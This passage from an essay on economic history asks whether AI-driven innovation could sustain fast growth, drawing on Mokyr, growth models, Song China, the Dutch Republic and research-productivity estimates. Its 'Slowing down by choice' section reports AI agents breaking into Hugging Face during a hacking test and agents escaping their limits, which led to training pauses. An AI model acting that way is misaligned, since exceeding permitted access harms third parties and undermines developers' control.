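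He also shuffled the publication dates within each field, and the link disappeared, as it should if the order of events matters. He then had a modern language model rewrite every title in a plainer style. The positive results after 1740 held, but the earlier results were less stable, and in one version the negative figure for 1680–1699 became neutral.

Much of what practical writers borrowed before 1720 was old learning, and there was still little experimental science they could use. The individual titles behind the early negative results don't suggest that the new physics led craftsmen astray. Ten of the 717 prescriptive titles from 1660 to 1719 account for more than a third of the negative link. They include a collection of royal household recipes and remedies, a cookery book, two manuals on treating horses and an edition of Byzantine advice on farming. Only a few applied recent science,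 such as a description of Villette's great burning-glass, which could melt metal but needed strong sunshine. The negative link came from astronomy, which then included almanacs and astrology, and from mathematics and encyclopedias. Applied physics and chemistry never had a significantly negative effect.

By the 1740s and 1750s there was more. The titles that contribute most to the later positive link include a guide to the microscope, an essay meant to establish the principles of brewing, and John Dollond's 1758 patent for a telescope lens that combined different kinds of glass.

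Koschnick describes his results as associations, and they cannot prove that borrowing made books more innovative. An able author may both read widely and have good ideas, so borrowing and innovation could go together even if the reading contributed nothing. Comparing titles from the same field and year does not remove this problem, because authors within a field differ in ability.

Koschnick's innovation score also measures whether later titles resembled a book's, not whether the book was right or useful. One of the 20 highest-scoring physics titles is Alexander Ross's attack on Sir Kenelm Digby's natural philosophy, and Koschnick thinks it scores well because Digby was influential. The score is only weakly related to other signs of importance. Its correlation is 0.02 with later references to the same patents for 1720–1799, and 0.07 with the number of editions a book went through. Random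 errors in the score would tend to hide a real link, so they are not a reason to dismiss the result, but they make the size of the effect hard to trust.

The test does not measure national output either. The innovation score needs 20 years of later titles, so the results stop in 1779, before growth accelerated. They fit Mokyr's account of when useful exchange between theory and practice began, but they cannot show how much of the later growth came from that exchange.

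If a shortage of usable theory caused the first part of the delay, AI research starts in a much better position than Boyle did, because it can draw on physics and chemistry that already work. A similar delay is more likely in subjects where theory still predicts poorly. There, an AI system that produced many more theories might mostly add to the plausible advice that engineers have to check. Koschnick found that prescriptive works gained more from borrowing when their titles were closer to the language of precise measurement. This is again only an association, but it suggests that AI would help more if it also improved how people test and measure new ideas.

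### Did knowledge have to reach a threshold?

Even a useful exchange between theory and practice may be too weak to sustain itself. Suppose 100 improvements prompt 80 further ones, which prompt 64, and so on until the sequence dies out after about 500 improvements. If every 100 improvements prompted 101 more, the sequence would never die out. A small strengthening of the feedback could therefore end a very long period of slow progress, and it need not look dramatic. *Note on Technology and Critical Mass* (2005), a set of economics lecture notes on Mokyr's work, describes the start of modern growth as such a phase transition, from negative to positive feedback. Koschnick's results are consistent with such a threshold but do not establish it, since a positive link between two kinds of knowledge can still be too weak to make growth self-sustaining.

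Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, offer a version with no role for theory at all. People make new goods by modifying an existing one or by combining several, as when inventors put an engine on a glider and got an aeroplane. If M is the number of kinds of goods, then

increase in M = P × (a₁ × M + a₂ × pairs + a₃ × triples + a₄ × sets of four)

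The pairs, triples and sets of four include every one that people could form from the M existing goods. P and the a's are constants that set the chance that a modification or combination yields something valuable. Combinations that use more goods are less likely to succeed.

The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of goods. Fifty goods make 1,225 pairs and 230,300 sets of four, while a hundred goods make 4,950 pairs and about 3.9 million sets of four. With the values Koppl and colleagues use for the a's, new goods appear about sixteen times as fast when there are 100 goods as when there are 50. The number of goods therefore stays almost flat for thousands of years and then shoots upwards, although the process behind it never changes. In the model, a takeoff was certain eventually, but that it happened in England around 1800 was largely an accident.

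Koppl and colleagues intend this model as a rival to all explanations that rely on a special cause, including Mokyr's. The model does show that a long delay need not mean anything was missing. But they chose its constants to match world output since AD 1, and other values would have put the takeoff in a different century, so the model cannot explain why the wait ended when it did. It also implies that growth in world output should keep accelerating, which it has not done since the mid-twentieth century.

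Another weakness is the assumption that every good remains available for new combinations. Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, studied what happens when inventions age. They found that the number of inventions can explode under some conditions if old inventions remain usable, but never does if they drop out of use over some typical length of time. Knowledge therefore matters again, because books, drawings and learned societies keep old techniques available to later inventors. Mokyr similarly argues that easier access to existing techniques makes them easier to recombine.

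Mokyr's own threshold applies to one technique at a time. It is the technique's minimum epistemic base, the least that people must know before they can invent it. For some techniques this is almost nothing, because a craftsman can find them by accident or trial and error. Nobody could have stumbled on magnetic resonance imaging without knowing the physics. On this view, the long delay was the time it took to build up enough knowledge for one technique after another, and there need not have been a single turning point. He adds that reaching the minimum is not enough, since a society may accumulate a great deal of knowledge that it never turns into techniques.

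The combinatorial model's simplest implication for AI is that faster trials would make everything happen sooner. P multiplies the whole right-hand side of the equation, so if P were ten times larger, the same history would take about a tenth of the time. An AI system that searched through combinations and recognised the good ones would raise P.

How far it could do so depends on what limits the search now. The economist Paul Romer pointed out that the ingredients of a children's chemistry set can be mixed in more ways than there are atoms in the universe. Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, concluded from a model of this sort that the ultimate limit on growth is our ability to process the abundance of possible ideas into usable form. AI would relieve that limit if it tested combinations, but not if it only proposed more of them. Testing would be easiest to speed up where a computer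 can do it, and hardest where someone has to grow a crop or build a plant. The Yale economist Songyuan Teng raises another possibility about recombination in general, that easy variations on old ideas crowd out fundamentally new ones.

### Were the new industries too small to matter?

The second part of the delay, from the machines of the 1760s to fast growth after 1815, is easier to explain. A few industries grew very quickly, but they were a small part of the economy. Between 1770 and 1815, British cotton output rose about 23-fold, or roughly 7% a year, and iron output rose four and a half times. Most other industries grew by between 40% and 200% over the same 45 years. Brewing, milling, leather and the older textile trades grew more slowly than cotton and iron but together earned more.

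Older estimates of British growth gave too much weight to fast-growing industries. Walther Hoffmann, for instance, assumed that industries without records grew as fast as the average of those with records, which in effect doubled the weights of cotton and iron in industrial output from 6% to 12% each. In *Output growth and the British industrial revolution*, Crafts and Harley (1992) restated the case for a much more gradual acceleration. Figures based largely on their estimates show that industrial output rose nearly tenfold between 1760 and 1861, but agricultural output rose less than threefold and output per person by only about two thirds.

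In a later review, Crafts reported new evidence that industry was considerably larger in the mid-eighteenth century than he and Harley had assumed. If industry started with more workers, more of its later growth came from higher output per worker rather than from added workers. Industrial productivity must therefore have grown faster than their early work implied, though still more slowly than earlier historians had claimed. He concluded that their finding of slow overall growth still basically held.

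As Christiano pointed out, a fast-growing sector barely affects the total while it is small, and a simple example shows how long that can last. A new sector produces 2% of an economy's output and grows by 5% a year, while everything else grows by 0.2%. The growth of the whole economy is the average of the two rates, weighted by their shares of output:

total growth = share of new sector × 5% + share of the rest × 0.2%

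At the start, overall growth is 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0.2%, or about 0.3% a year. The new sector outgrows the rest by about 4.8% a year, so its share rises, but slowly.

| Years from start | New sector's share of output | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.3% |
| 25 | 6% | 0.5% |
| 54 | 20% | 1.2% |
| 75 | 41% | 2.1% |

The new sector takes about 54 years to reach a fifth of output and lift total growth to about 1.2%. During that time no technique starts to improve faster, and nobody overcomes any obstacle. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for Britain, but the wait is about as long as the one between the first spinning machines and the faster growth of the 1820s and 1830s.

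A successful new industry usually cuts its prices, and this makes the wait longer because the share that matters is the sector's share of the value of output. If the new sector's prices fell by 2% a year relative to everything else, the value of its output would grow by only about 2.9% a year, and it would take about 94 years to reach a fifth of the total. Ignoring this effect distorted some earlier estimates for Britain. One index of textile production kept its 1801 weights even though cotton had since become much cheaper, so by 1841 cotton made up about three quarters of the index but only about 40% of the value added by textile producers.

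This explanation accounts well for the half-century after 1760. It does not explain the three centuries before, when there was no fast-growing sector of this kind, or why cotton and iron began to grow so fast.

Like the early cotton industry, AI companies are growing very fast from a tiny base. Anthropic's annualized revenue was above $65 billion at the end of July, according to *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, August 2026). OpenAI's was nearly $70 billion, according to *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, September 2026). Together they take in about $135 billion a year, or about 0.11% of a world output of roughly $120 trillion. *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) put OpenAI's figure at $6 billion in 2024 and just over $20 billion in 2025, so it has more than tripled each year.

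The latest figures are unaudited and come from unnamed sources. They are also annualized, so they project recent sales over a full year. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of AI's contribution to output. Part of it pays for chips, electricity and other inputs that count as the output of other industries, which makes 0.11% too high, but the figure also leaves out every other company that sells AI.

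The table shows how long AI, starting from that share, would take to reach a tenth of world output if the rest of the economy grew by 3% a year.

| Yearly growth of AI revenue | Years to reach 10% of world output |
|---|---|
| 200% (tripling) | 4 |
| 100% (doubling) | 7 |
| 50% | 12 |
| 20% | 30 |

If revenue tripled once more, it would add about $270 billion, or 0.2% of world output. That would be hard to distinguish from an ordinary good year, so the lack of a visible jump in world growth so far is weak evidence against a later one. A few more years of tripling would make the effect unmistakable, but *Explosive growth from substitution* already gave the reason to doubt that the industry can keep growing this fast as it gets larger. The wait for a visible effect depends less on AI's starting share than on its growth rate. If the true share were five times higher, the wait would be only about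 a year and a half shorter if revenue tripled every year, though more than ten years shorter if it grew by 20% a year.

Falling prices could slow the rise in AI's share of output, as they did for cotton. If the price of a given task fell by two thirds each year and customers bought three times as much, revenue would not grow. Sales of cheaper cloth eventually reached a limit because people want only so much of it. Demand for AI may have a much higher limit if AI can do the work of many industries, but its share of output will rise only if customers increase their purchases faster than its prices fall.

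## Why did earlier bursts of growth stall, and could AI-driven innovation stall too?

A new industry may also stop growing before it is large enough to transform an economy. Many societies before 1800 had periods of rising output and invention that later ended. In *Efflorescences and economic growth in world history* (2002), the historical sociologist Jack Goldstone calls such periods *efflorescences*. During them, population and towns grew while living standards and techniques improved. His examples include medieval Europe, the Dutch golden age and China under the Qing dynasty (1644–1912).

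*Why and where did modern economic growth begin?* (Goldstone, 2015) describes modern growth as a sustained acceleration in income per person that comes from innovation in many areas at once, including energy, transport and the organisation of production. A boom in iron or cotton alone would not count. By this standard, a decade of fast growth from AI could still turn out to be an efflorescence, meaning a temporary burst of growth.

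### Song China

The Northern Song dynasty ruled most of China from 960 to 1127. Chinese ironmakers were smelting with coke in the eleventh century, about six centuries before English ones, and China also had printing, gunpowder and the magnetic compass. Farmers planted champa rice, a variety with higher yields.

In *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, Broadberry, Guan and Li (2021) estimated Chinese output from records of farmland, crop yields, salt, metals and the numbers of soldiers and officials. The table restates their figures, with incomes in 1990 dollars adjusted for differences in prices.

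| Year | Population (980 = 100) | Total output (980 = 100) | Income per person (1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 980 | 100 | 100 | 830 |
| 1020 | 133 | 163 | 1,020 |
| 1120 | 337 | 296 | 730 |
| 1400 | 193 | 178 | 770 |

Income per person rose by about 23% in forty years, or 0.5% a year, and then fell for a century. Total output kept growing and had nearly tripled by 1120, but the population had more than tripled. The figures for 1400 cover the larger territory of the Ming dynasty, and the series has no estimates between 1120 and 1400.

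These numbers are rough. In a fuller paper, *China, Europe and the Great Divergence* (2017), the same three economists judged their output figures for the Northern Song to be accurate to within 5 to 15%. Errors of about 10% in opposite directions in 980 and 1020 would erase the rise in income. The method can also capture little industrial progress. It assumes that textile output grew only as fast as the population, so if Song weavers became more productive, the estimates would miss it.

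Historians disagree even more about iron. Robert Hartwell claimed in the 1960s that China produced 150,000 tons in 1078, but Broadberry and colleagues use a later estimate of 13,500 tons. Hartwell often seems to have multiplied government quotas by ten, assuming they were a tenth of output. The dispute has little effect on income estimates, though, because iron was a very small part of the economy.

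The same series casts doubt on one of Goldstone's examples, Qing China. Between 1700 and 1840, China's total output rose by about three quarters, but income per person fell by more than 40%.

### The Dutch Republic

Dutch shipbuilders of the late sixteenth century developed the *fluyt*, a cheap cargo ship that needed only a small crew, and Dutch millwrights used wind power to saw timber. Works in Progress' *The secret cause of the industrial revolution* dates the Dutch golden age to 1500–1680. By its end, most of the population lived in towns and worked in industry or commerce, but more than a century of relative stagnation followed.

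Estimates for Holland, the richest province, make the slowdown harder to see. Income per person there grew by an average of 0.19% a year from 1347 to 1807, rising about 2.4-fold with large swings (van Zanden and van Leeuwen 2012, *Persistent but not consistent*). Goldstone sees a cycle of growth in this series. *Two concerns about the interpretation of the estimates of historical national accounts* objects that regression analysis finds no statistically significant break in the trend. This is weak evidence against a slowdown, because the test could easily miss a real one in a series that swings so much.

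An earlier estimate is less favourable to the golden age. Van Zanden (2002), in *Taking the measure of the early modern economy*, found that Holland's economy had already changed a great deal between 1350 and 1500, and that growth per person was limited from the 1510s to the early nineteenth century.

Dutch growth was slow on any of these readings, since at 0.19% a year income takes 365 years to double. But the Dutch mainly failed to accelerate, whereas Song China lost gains it had already made. Broadberry and colleagues estimated in 2017 that Dutch income per person in 1750 was still 42% above that of the Yangzi delta, a rich region of China.

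### The computer boom

The closest modern case is the American productivity boom of about 1995 to 2005, when firms adopted personal computers and the internet. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at the Oxford Internet Institute, notes in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) that output per hour grew by roughly 3% a year during the boom, which then faded. He considers this the only burst of fast productivity growth in the United States since the 1970s.

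The gains from such a boom remain after it ends. Suppose output per hour grows by 3% a year for ten years instead of 1.5%. It ends up about 16% higher than it would have been, and it stays higher after growth returns to 1.5%.

In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), the economist Diane Coyle credits the spread of broadband with adding about one percentage point to American growth in the late 1990s. Few homes had broadband then, so the figure probably better describes the effect of information technology as a whole. Anthropic's extreme scenario of 15% growth would require a boost over ten times as large.

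Some commentators compare AI to electricity, which took decades to raise productivity but eventually raised it a great deal. In *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) says he thinks other episodes deserve equal weight. He points to the "disappointingly early petering out" of the computer boom, and to the great boom after the Second World War, which he says was not driven by radical new technologies. These cases suggest that we can infer little about how long growth will last from how impressive a technology is.

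### Did people run out of improvements?

Mokyr's account implies that earlier bursts of growth ended because people knew too little about why their techniques worked. Song ironmakers could learn to smelt with coke without knowing any chemistry, but once trial and error stopped yielding improvements, they had no theory to help them find new ones. The Dutch case also fits this explanation, since the best-known Dutch inventions came around 1600, more than a century before the period in which Koschnick finds that innovative practical books in England drew on theory.

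However, a thin epistemic base should make progress level off, and it does not explain why Chinese incomes fell by 28% in the century after 1020. Nor does it explain why productivity growth faded even though engineers understood the physics of computer chips very well and chips kept improving after 2005. A wide epistemic base may be necessary for lasting growth, but it is clearly not sufficient.

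AI could widen epistemic bases, but it can also produce techniques that work without anyone knowing why. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence but does not explain how the protein folds. Biologists who rely on its predictions are in a similar position to the physicians who knew that citrus fruit prevented scurvy but did not know why. They have a method that works, but they cannot easily tell in advance where it will fail.

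Frey thinks AI does well where there is plenty of precedent and poorly where there is little. In *Why progress stops*, a conversation with Pethokoukis, he gives the example of the board game Go. A program beat the world champion in 2016, but in 2023 human amateurs beat the best programs by leading them into positions they would not have met in training. If he is right, AI might be good at refining existing techniques but would run into difficulty as research moved further from what people already know.

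Checking an AI's answer takes time even when the answer is correct. Frey calls this the *verification tax*. He cites a study of customer support, where answers were fairly easy to judge and an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14%. He contrasts it with a trial in which experienced programmers, working on software they knew well, took about 19% longer when they could use AI. That trial used tools from early 2025, and AI systems have improved greatly since, so the slowdown may not recur. But checking still takes expertise, and firms that train fewer beginners may later have too few experts to do it.

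One reply is that AI also produces explanations. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. This removes most of the work of checking a result, though mathematicians must still confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. OpenAI warns that results without such proofs could contain errors.

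These proofs are good evidence that AI can do more than repeat what people have already worked out. They are weaker evidence that AI will widen the epistemic base of industry. A computer can check a theorem without experiments, but theories about batteries or diseases need them, as Smeaton's rule about water-wheels did. A proof can also be correct but so long that nobody learns from it why the result holds.

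It may not matter whether people understand a technique if AI systems are the ones improving it. A later system might use what an earlier one had learned, much as engineers build on a theory. This would work as long as the systems could handle each new problem. If they failed, people would have to continue with techniques they had never understood.

### Did population growth or war take the gains?

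Population growth explains the fall in Song incomes better than a lack of theory does. Between 1020 and 1120, the population grew about two and a half times, while farm output grew by only about three quarters. Champa rice helped raise rice yields by about 18% over the dynasty, but farmland per person fell. The historian Mark Elvin argued that China was later caught in a *high-level equilibrium trap*, in which labour was so plentiful and materials so scarce that labour-saving machines were not worth building.

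Population growth cannot explain the Dutch slowdown. Holland's population declined for much of the century after 1680, and the Dutch imported a great deal of their grain. It also cannot explain why the computer boom ended, since modern economies depend little on farmland per person.

Because of the demographic transition, human population growth is unlikely to absorb the gains from AI, but AI workers could multiply much faster than people. If firms spent all their extra output on more of these workers, people's consumption might hardly rise even as the economy grew quickly. If the electricity supply could not keep up, each additional AI worker would add less to output than the last, as each additional farmer did in Song China.

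War did more visible damage than population growth, but it explains China's loss of output much better than the earlier decline in living standards. Invaders from the north-east captured the Song capital in 1127, and the Mongols completed their conquest of China in 1279. Between 1120 and 1400, the population fell by about 43% and total output by about 40%. But income per person had already been falling for a century before the capital was captured, and it was slightly higher in 1400 than in 1120.

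The Dutch fought repeated wars with England and France, whose governments also tried to exclude them from trade. This helps explain the bad years. Van Zanden and van Leeuwen (2011), in *The character of growth before 'modern economic growth'*, attribute Holland's unstable growth mainly to harvests and to shocks in international trade and shipping. War does less to explain why growth was so slow even when averaged over four centuries.

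War could interrupt AI progress because Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and a conflict there could halt much of the supply. Rebuilding the factories elsewhere would take years. But engineers in many countries know how AI systems work, and copies of the software are widespread, so even a major war would probably interrupt progress for much less time than the wars that followed the Song did, unless it destroyed industry across the world.

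### Did established interests block new methods?

The historian Donald Cardwell observed that no country had stayed technologically creative for long. Mokyr named this pattern *Cardwell's law* and explained it politically. People who profit from existing techniques use the wealth and influence they gain to obstruct whatever would replace those techniques. Europe as a whole escaped this pattern because it contained many rival states, so an inventor who met resistance in one could go to another.

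Works in Progress describes reforms that powerful groups blocked. Spanish nobles, the church and town oligarchies stopped a single income tax in 1746, and a court in Paris refused to register reforms to property and taxation in 1776. In England, by contrast, the revolution of 1688 gave power to Parliament, which landowners controlled. Parliament passed about 25 acts per session before 1689 and 200 in the late eighteenth century, many of them to consolidate farmland or improve transport. Landowners supported these changes because they expected to profit. These examples show that established interests do not always oppose change, though they concern land and taxes more than new machines.

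Frey's book *How Progress Ends* (2025) combines this explanation with another. He argues that nobody knows at first which version of a new technology will succeed, so a decentralised economy helps by letting many people try different versions. Once the best version is clear, growth comes from producing it on a large scale, which centralised institutions may do well. Returns eventually diminish and the economy needs something new, but by then established firms and officials have reasons to prevent it.

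The Soviet Union is his clearest example. It grew quickly for about four decades by expanding heavy industry, where planners could judge a factory manager by comparing one factory with another. They could not judge a new invention this way. A Soviet aircraft engineer had perhaps three or four places to ask for money, and if they all refused, the idea went no further. In the United States, one investment firm turned down Google in 1999, but others were free to back it.

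Frey also applies the argument to China. The Tang and Song bureaucracy could build on a scale that Europe could not match, but it left little room for independent experiments, and its examinations drew talented people into government. Under the Qing, the central state weakened, and guilds protected their crafts from competition. The argument fits the Qing better than the Song, because the Song bureaucracy was in place both when incomes rose and when they fell. It fits the Dutch Republic poorly, because power there was already widely dispersed.

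Frey blames the end of the computer boom on lobbying, on patent examiners who approve large firms' weak patents and later take jobs at those firms, and on firms that buy competitors to shut them down. But by his own account, lobbying and market concentration have been rising since the 1990s, so they were already growing during the boom and do not readily explain why it ended. In Chicago Booth's *Why Human Progress Is Not Inevitable*, he concedes that his book may not have fully answered the question.

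AI itself shows that a technology can advance despite an established firm's reluctance. Researchers at Google developed the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Frey suspects that Google held back from launching a chatbot because it feared losing search revenue, but OpenAI launched ChatGPT anyway. AI companies may later become obstacles themselves. If another kind of AI proved better than large language models, the firms that had spent hundreds of billions of dollars on those models would have a strong reason to resist it.

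Frey sees two forces that have overcome such resistance in the past. One is rivalry between states, as when Prussia abolished its guilds after Napoleon defeated it in 1806. The other is public pressure, such as the pressure that led to American antitrust law. The United States and China are rivals in AI, but Frey thinks power is becoming more centralised in both countries, which could leave fewer people free to try something different.

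Carl Benedikt Frey says he would be surprised if AI did not raise growth at all. But he told the World Economic Forum (2026) that most material progress comes from doing new things. If people had only automated existing work since 1800, he said, we would have cheap textiles and productive farms but no antibiotics or aeroplanes. Partridge's *Carl Benedikt Frey* (2026), a November interview in the investment magazine MoneyWeek, is headlined "Don't expect AI to work miracles" and opens with his view that new technology does not necessarily boost productivity.

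Some obstacles to innovation don't protect anyone's profits. In Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, the London School of Economics economist expects AI to be about as important as the Industrial Revolution and to raise productivity growth considerably. But he points out that however many cancer drugs AI proposed, each would still need years of clinical trials and regulatory approval. Governments could speed up the approvals, but patients would still need time to respond to a drug.

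Governments do not yet seem close to blocking AI. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most powerful models, takes effect in January 2027. But the European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). President Trump is more reluctant to slow AI than some of the people developing it, according to the Associated Press article *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026).

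### Slowing down by choice

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their own AI work. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some riskier training for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

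On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that developers needed to pace their work, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Later that month, after more incidents, OpenAI again paused training of its latest models. The company said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press.

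In a stall, researchers keep working but achieve less and less, whereas in a pause like this they could go further but choose to wait. The difference should show when they resume. If earlier methods still bring improvements, the pause has only delayed them by two weeks, about 4% of a year. If the methods no longer work, something other than the pause was wrong.

A deliberate slowdown could still become a stall. OpenAI's September pause had no fixed end because it depended on finding safeguards that might be hard to develop. Developers know how to train capable systems but do not fully understand why those systems behave as they do, so in Mokyr's terms, their training methods have a thin epistemic base. When an agent breaks out of its limits, developers may have to look for a remedy by trial and error and may not know whether it will work on the next model.

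Politics could also prolong a slowdown. Frey warns that established firms may take over rules meant to slow a technology and keep them in place for a long time. A requirement for expensive outside evaluation, for example, would burden a new company more than OpenAI or Anthropic. A pause by one company does little to slow the industry if its rivals continue, but an agreement that bound them all would weaken the competition that, according to Mokyr and Frey, protects innovation.

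Chinese metal production shows how long the effects of a government's choices can last. The Ming state greatly cut its minting of coins and, for a time, its production of weapons. The Ming statesman Qiu Jun estimated that metal output was a tenth to a fifth of its level under the previous dynasty. Private producers fully made up the loss only under the Qing, when the government gave up its ban on private production.

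## How much new knowledge does more research effort produce?

Whether AI-driven innovation could sustain itself depends on how much each round of discovery adds to the next. Economists describe this with an *idea production function*, an equation relating the growth of technology to research effort and to the technology already reached. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, proposed a widely used version in 1995:

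growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, R is research effort, and δ, λ and β are constants. The exponent λ determines how much faster technology grows when more people do research. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers raises the growth rate by about 62%. The exponent β determines how much harder progress becomes as technology advances. If β is 1, the same number of researchers produces half the growth rate once technology has doubled.

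For technology to grow at a constant rate, the gain from extra researchers must exactly offset the growing difficulty. R^λ must therefore rise as fast as A^β, so

λ × growth of R = β × growth of A

and technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research effort. The ratio λ/β is the *returns to research*, or r. If r is 0.5 and research effort grows by 4% a year, technology grows by 2% a year. Cumulative effort then also grows by 4% a year, so r is the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

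The equation helps separate the parts of Mokyr's account. Easier access to knowledge would raise δ, because the same effort would achieve more. If β is above zero, a one-time rise in δ speeds up growth only temporarily, because further progress gets harder. Lasting growth requires research effort to keep rising, or β to fall. A wider epistemic base might lower β by helping people find further improvements after they have made the easy ones.

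### When AI does the research

The number of human researchers grows slowly, but AI could make research effort depend on technology itself. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, A is the efficiency of that software, and total computing power stays fixed. Whenever A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. R is then proportional to A, and

growth rate of A ∝ A^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ−β)

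Growth speeds up if r exceeds 1 (λ is greater than β) and slows down if r is below 1. The table shows one case of each, with λ at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes one year.

| β | r | Change in growth rate with each doubling of A | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | × 0.81 | 6.5 years | 30 years |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | × 1.15 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |

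In the second case, infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years, so some limit must stop them before then, as with the curve Roodman fitted to world output.

An r below 1 rules out runaway acceleration but not a large burst of growth. If software efficiency had been doubling every year and AI suddenly supplied ten times as much research effort, then with λ at 0.7, efficiency would at first grow five times as fast. With β at 1, growth would then slow, but efficiency would rise about 215-fold before growth fell back to its old rate. That rise would take just under four years, compared with nearly eight at the old rate.

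### Estimates from population

In *Population Growth and Technological Change*, Kremer (1993) used the longest record available, estimates of the human population since one million BC, and treated the whole population as research effort. In his simplest model, everyone has the same chance of inventing something and everyone can use an invention once it exists, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. Better technology also lets the land feed more people, so the population's growth rate should be proportional to its size.

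His figures broadly fit this until the later twentieth century. He puts the population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 900 million in 1800. Across the whole record, annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people.

Kremer also worked out values for a more general model with the same form as Jones's equation. They amount to a λ of 1.2 and a β of 0.6, and therefore an r of 2. Kremer assumed that technology now grows by 2% a year and population by 1% in the countries that do most research, and r is the ratio of these two rates. He used the ancient data only to find λ and β separately, given that ratio.

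The historical population data are weak evidence. The figures before 200 BC rest on archaeology and anthropology, and Garfinkel doubted that some of them have much basis at all. Kremer anticipated part of this criticism. If historians underestimate the population at one date, growth after that date looks too fast, so random errors should hide the link he found between larger populations and faster growth, not create it. But his result also depends on which dates he includes. When he used only 11 evenly spaced dates instead of all 37, the estimated effect of an extra billion people on the population growth rate doubled to about 1.1 percentage points.

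Kremer had better evidence that population matters at all. Among societies with no contact with one another, those that began with more people had faster technological change. This pattern supports a λ above zero but doesn't give a precise value for r.

Jones (*Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?*, 1999) took his population figures from Kremer, so the two studies are not independent evidence. In his simulation, the number of new ideas per year rises about 110,000-fold between 25,000 BC and the twentieth century. He attributes a factor of 108 to the larger population, a factor of 4 to earlier discoveries that made new ones easier, and a factor of 245 to a rise in the share of resources that went to inventors, which he explains by better property rights.

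No records show what share of output ancient societies spent on invention, so Jones could only infer this share, the largest factor. A growing minority of people who tried to improve techniques, as in Mokyr's Industrial Enlightenment, would have much the same effect in the model. If either explanation is right, total population is a poor measure of research effort because it misses most of the increase in effort.

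### Estimates from research spending

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates how many researchers American spending on research and other intellectual property could have hired, by dividing that spending by the earnings of highly educated workers. This number rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while total factor productivity grew somewhat more slowly at the end of the period than at the start. Productivity growth per researcher therefore fell 41-fold.

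The national figure can fall even if research has not become harder, because an economy that makes more kinds of products may spread its researchers over more projects. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at single products and firms. The density of computer chips has doubled about every two years for decades, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85% of the firms they studied.

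For the American economy as a whole, their central estimate of β is about 3.1 if λ is 1, which makes r about 0.32. After technology has doubled, the country would need about 8.6 times as many researchers to keep technology growing at the same rate. This r is lower than Kremer's value of 2 mostly because it is based on research effort, which has grown several times faster than the population Kremer used.

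*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reanalysed the same national data. Dividing growth in productivity by growth in research effort gave 1.41% ÷ 5.15%, or about 0.27. A statistical model that allowed for random shocks gave about 0.25. This agreement is only weak support for the estimates, because all of these methods assume that research effort drives productivity, and the data hardly test that assumption. Research effort and productivity both rose so smoothly that their correlation is 0.97. As a result, 66 years of data are worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the possibility that λ is zero, in which case extra research effort would have had no effect.

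It is implausible that research contributes nothing, especially given the case studies. But the result means that the national value of r depends on already believing that the equation is right. Older studies do not settle the matter. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) tabulates estimates of λ from 0.10 to 0.85, and some of its source studies imply that existing knowledge makes faster growth easier rather than harder.

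### Estimates for software

Software is closer to the case of AI improving AI. Erdil and colleagues found their best data in Stockfish, a chess program that volunteers have improved for years. They measured its efficiency by how little computing it needed to play at a given strength, and research effort by the number of trial games developers ran to test changes. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, and dividing the first by the second gives an r of 2.4. Their statistical model gave only 0.83, so the simple method can evidently be wrong by a factor of three. The lower estimate suggests a feedback loop that would fade instead of accelerating, though its margin of error includes values above 1.

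For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress and the number of people who had published on the subject. The table lists the estimates from these data alongside the earlier ones. The value for chips is the 35% annual growth in density divided by the 6.8% annual growth in researchers that the study by Bloom and colleagues implies.

| Technology | Measure of research effort | r |
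|---|---|---|
| World technology (Kremer) | Population | 2 |
| US productivity | Research spending divided by wages | 0.25–0.32 |
| Computer chip density | Researchers | about 5 |
| Stockfish chess program | Tests of changes | 0.83 |
| Computer vision | Authors | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
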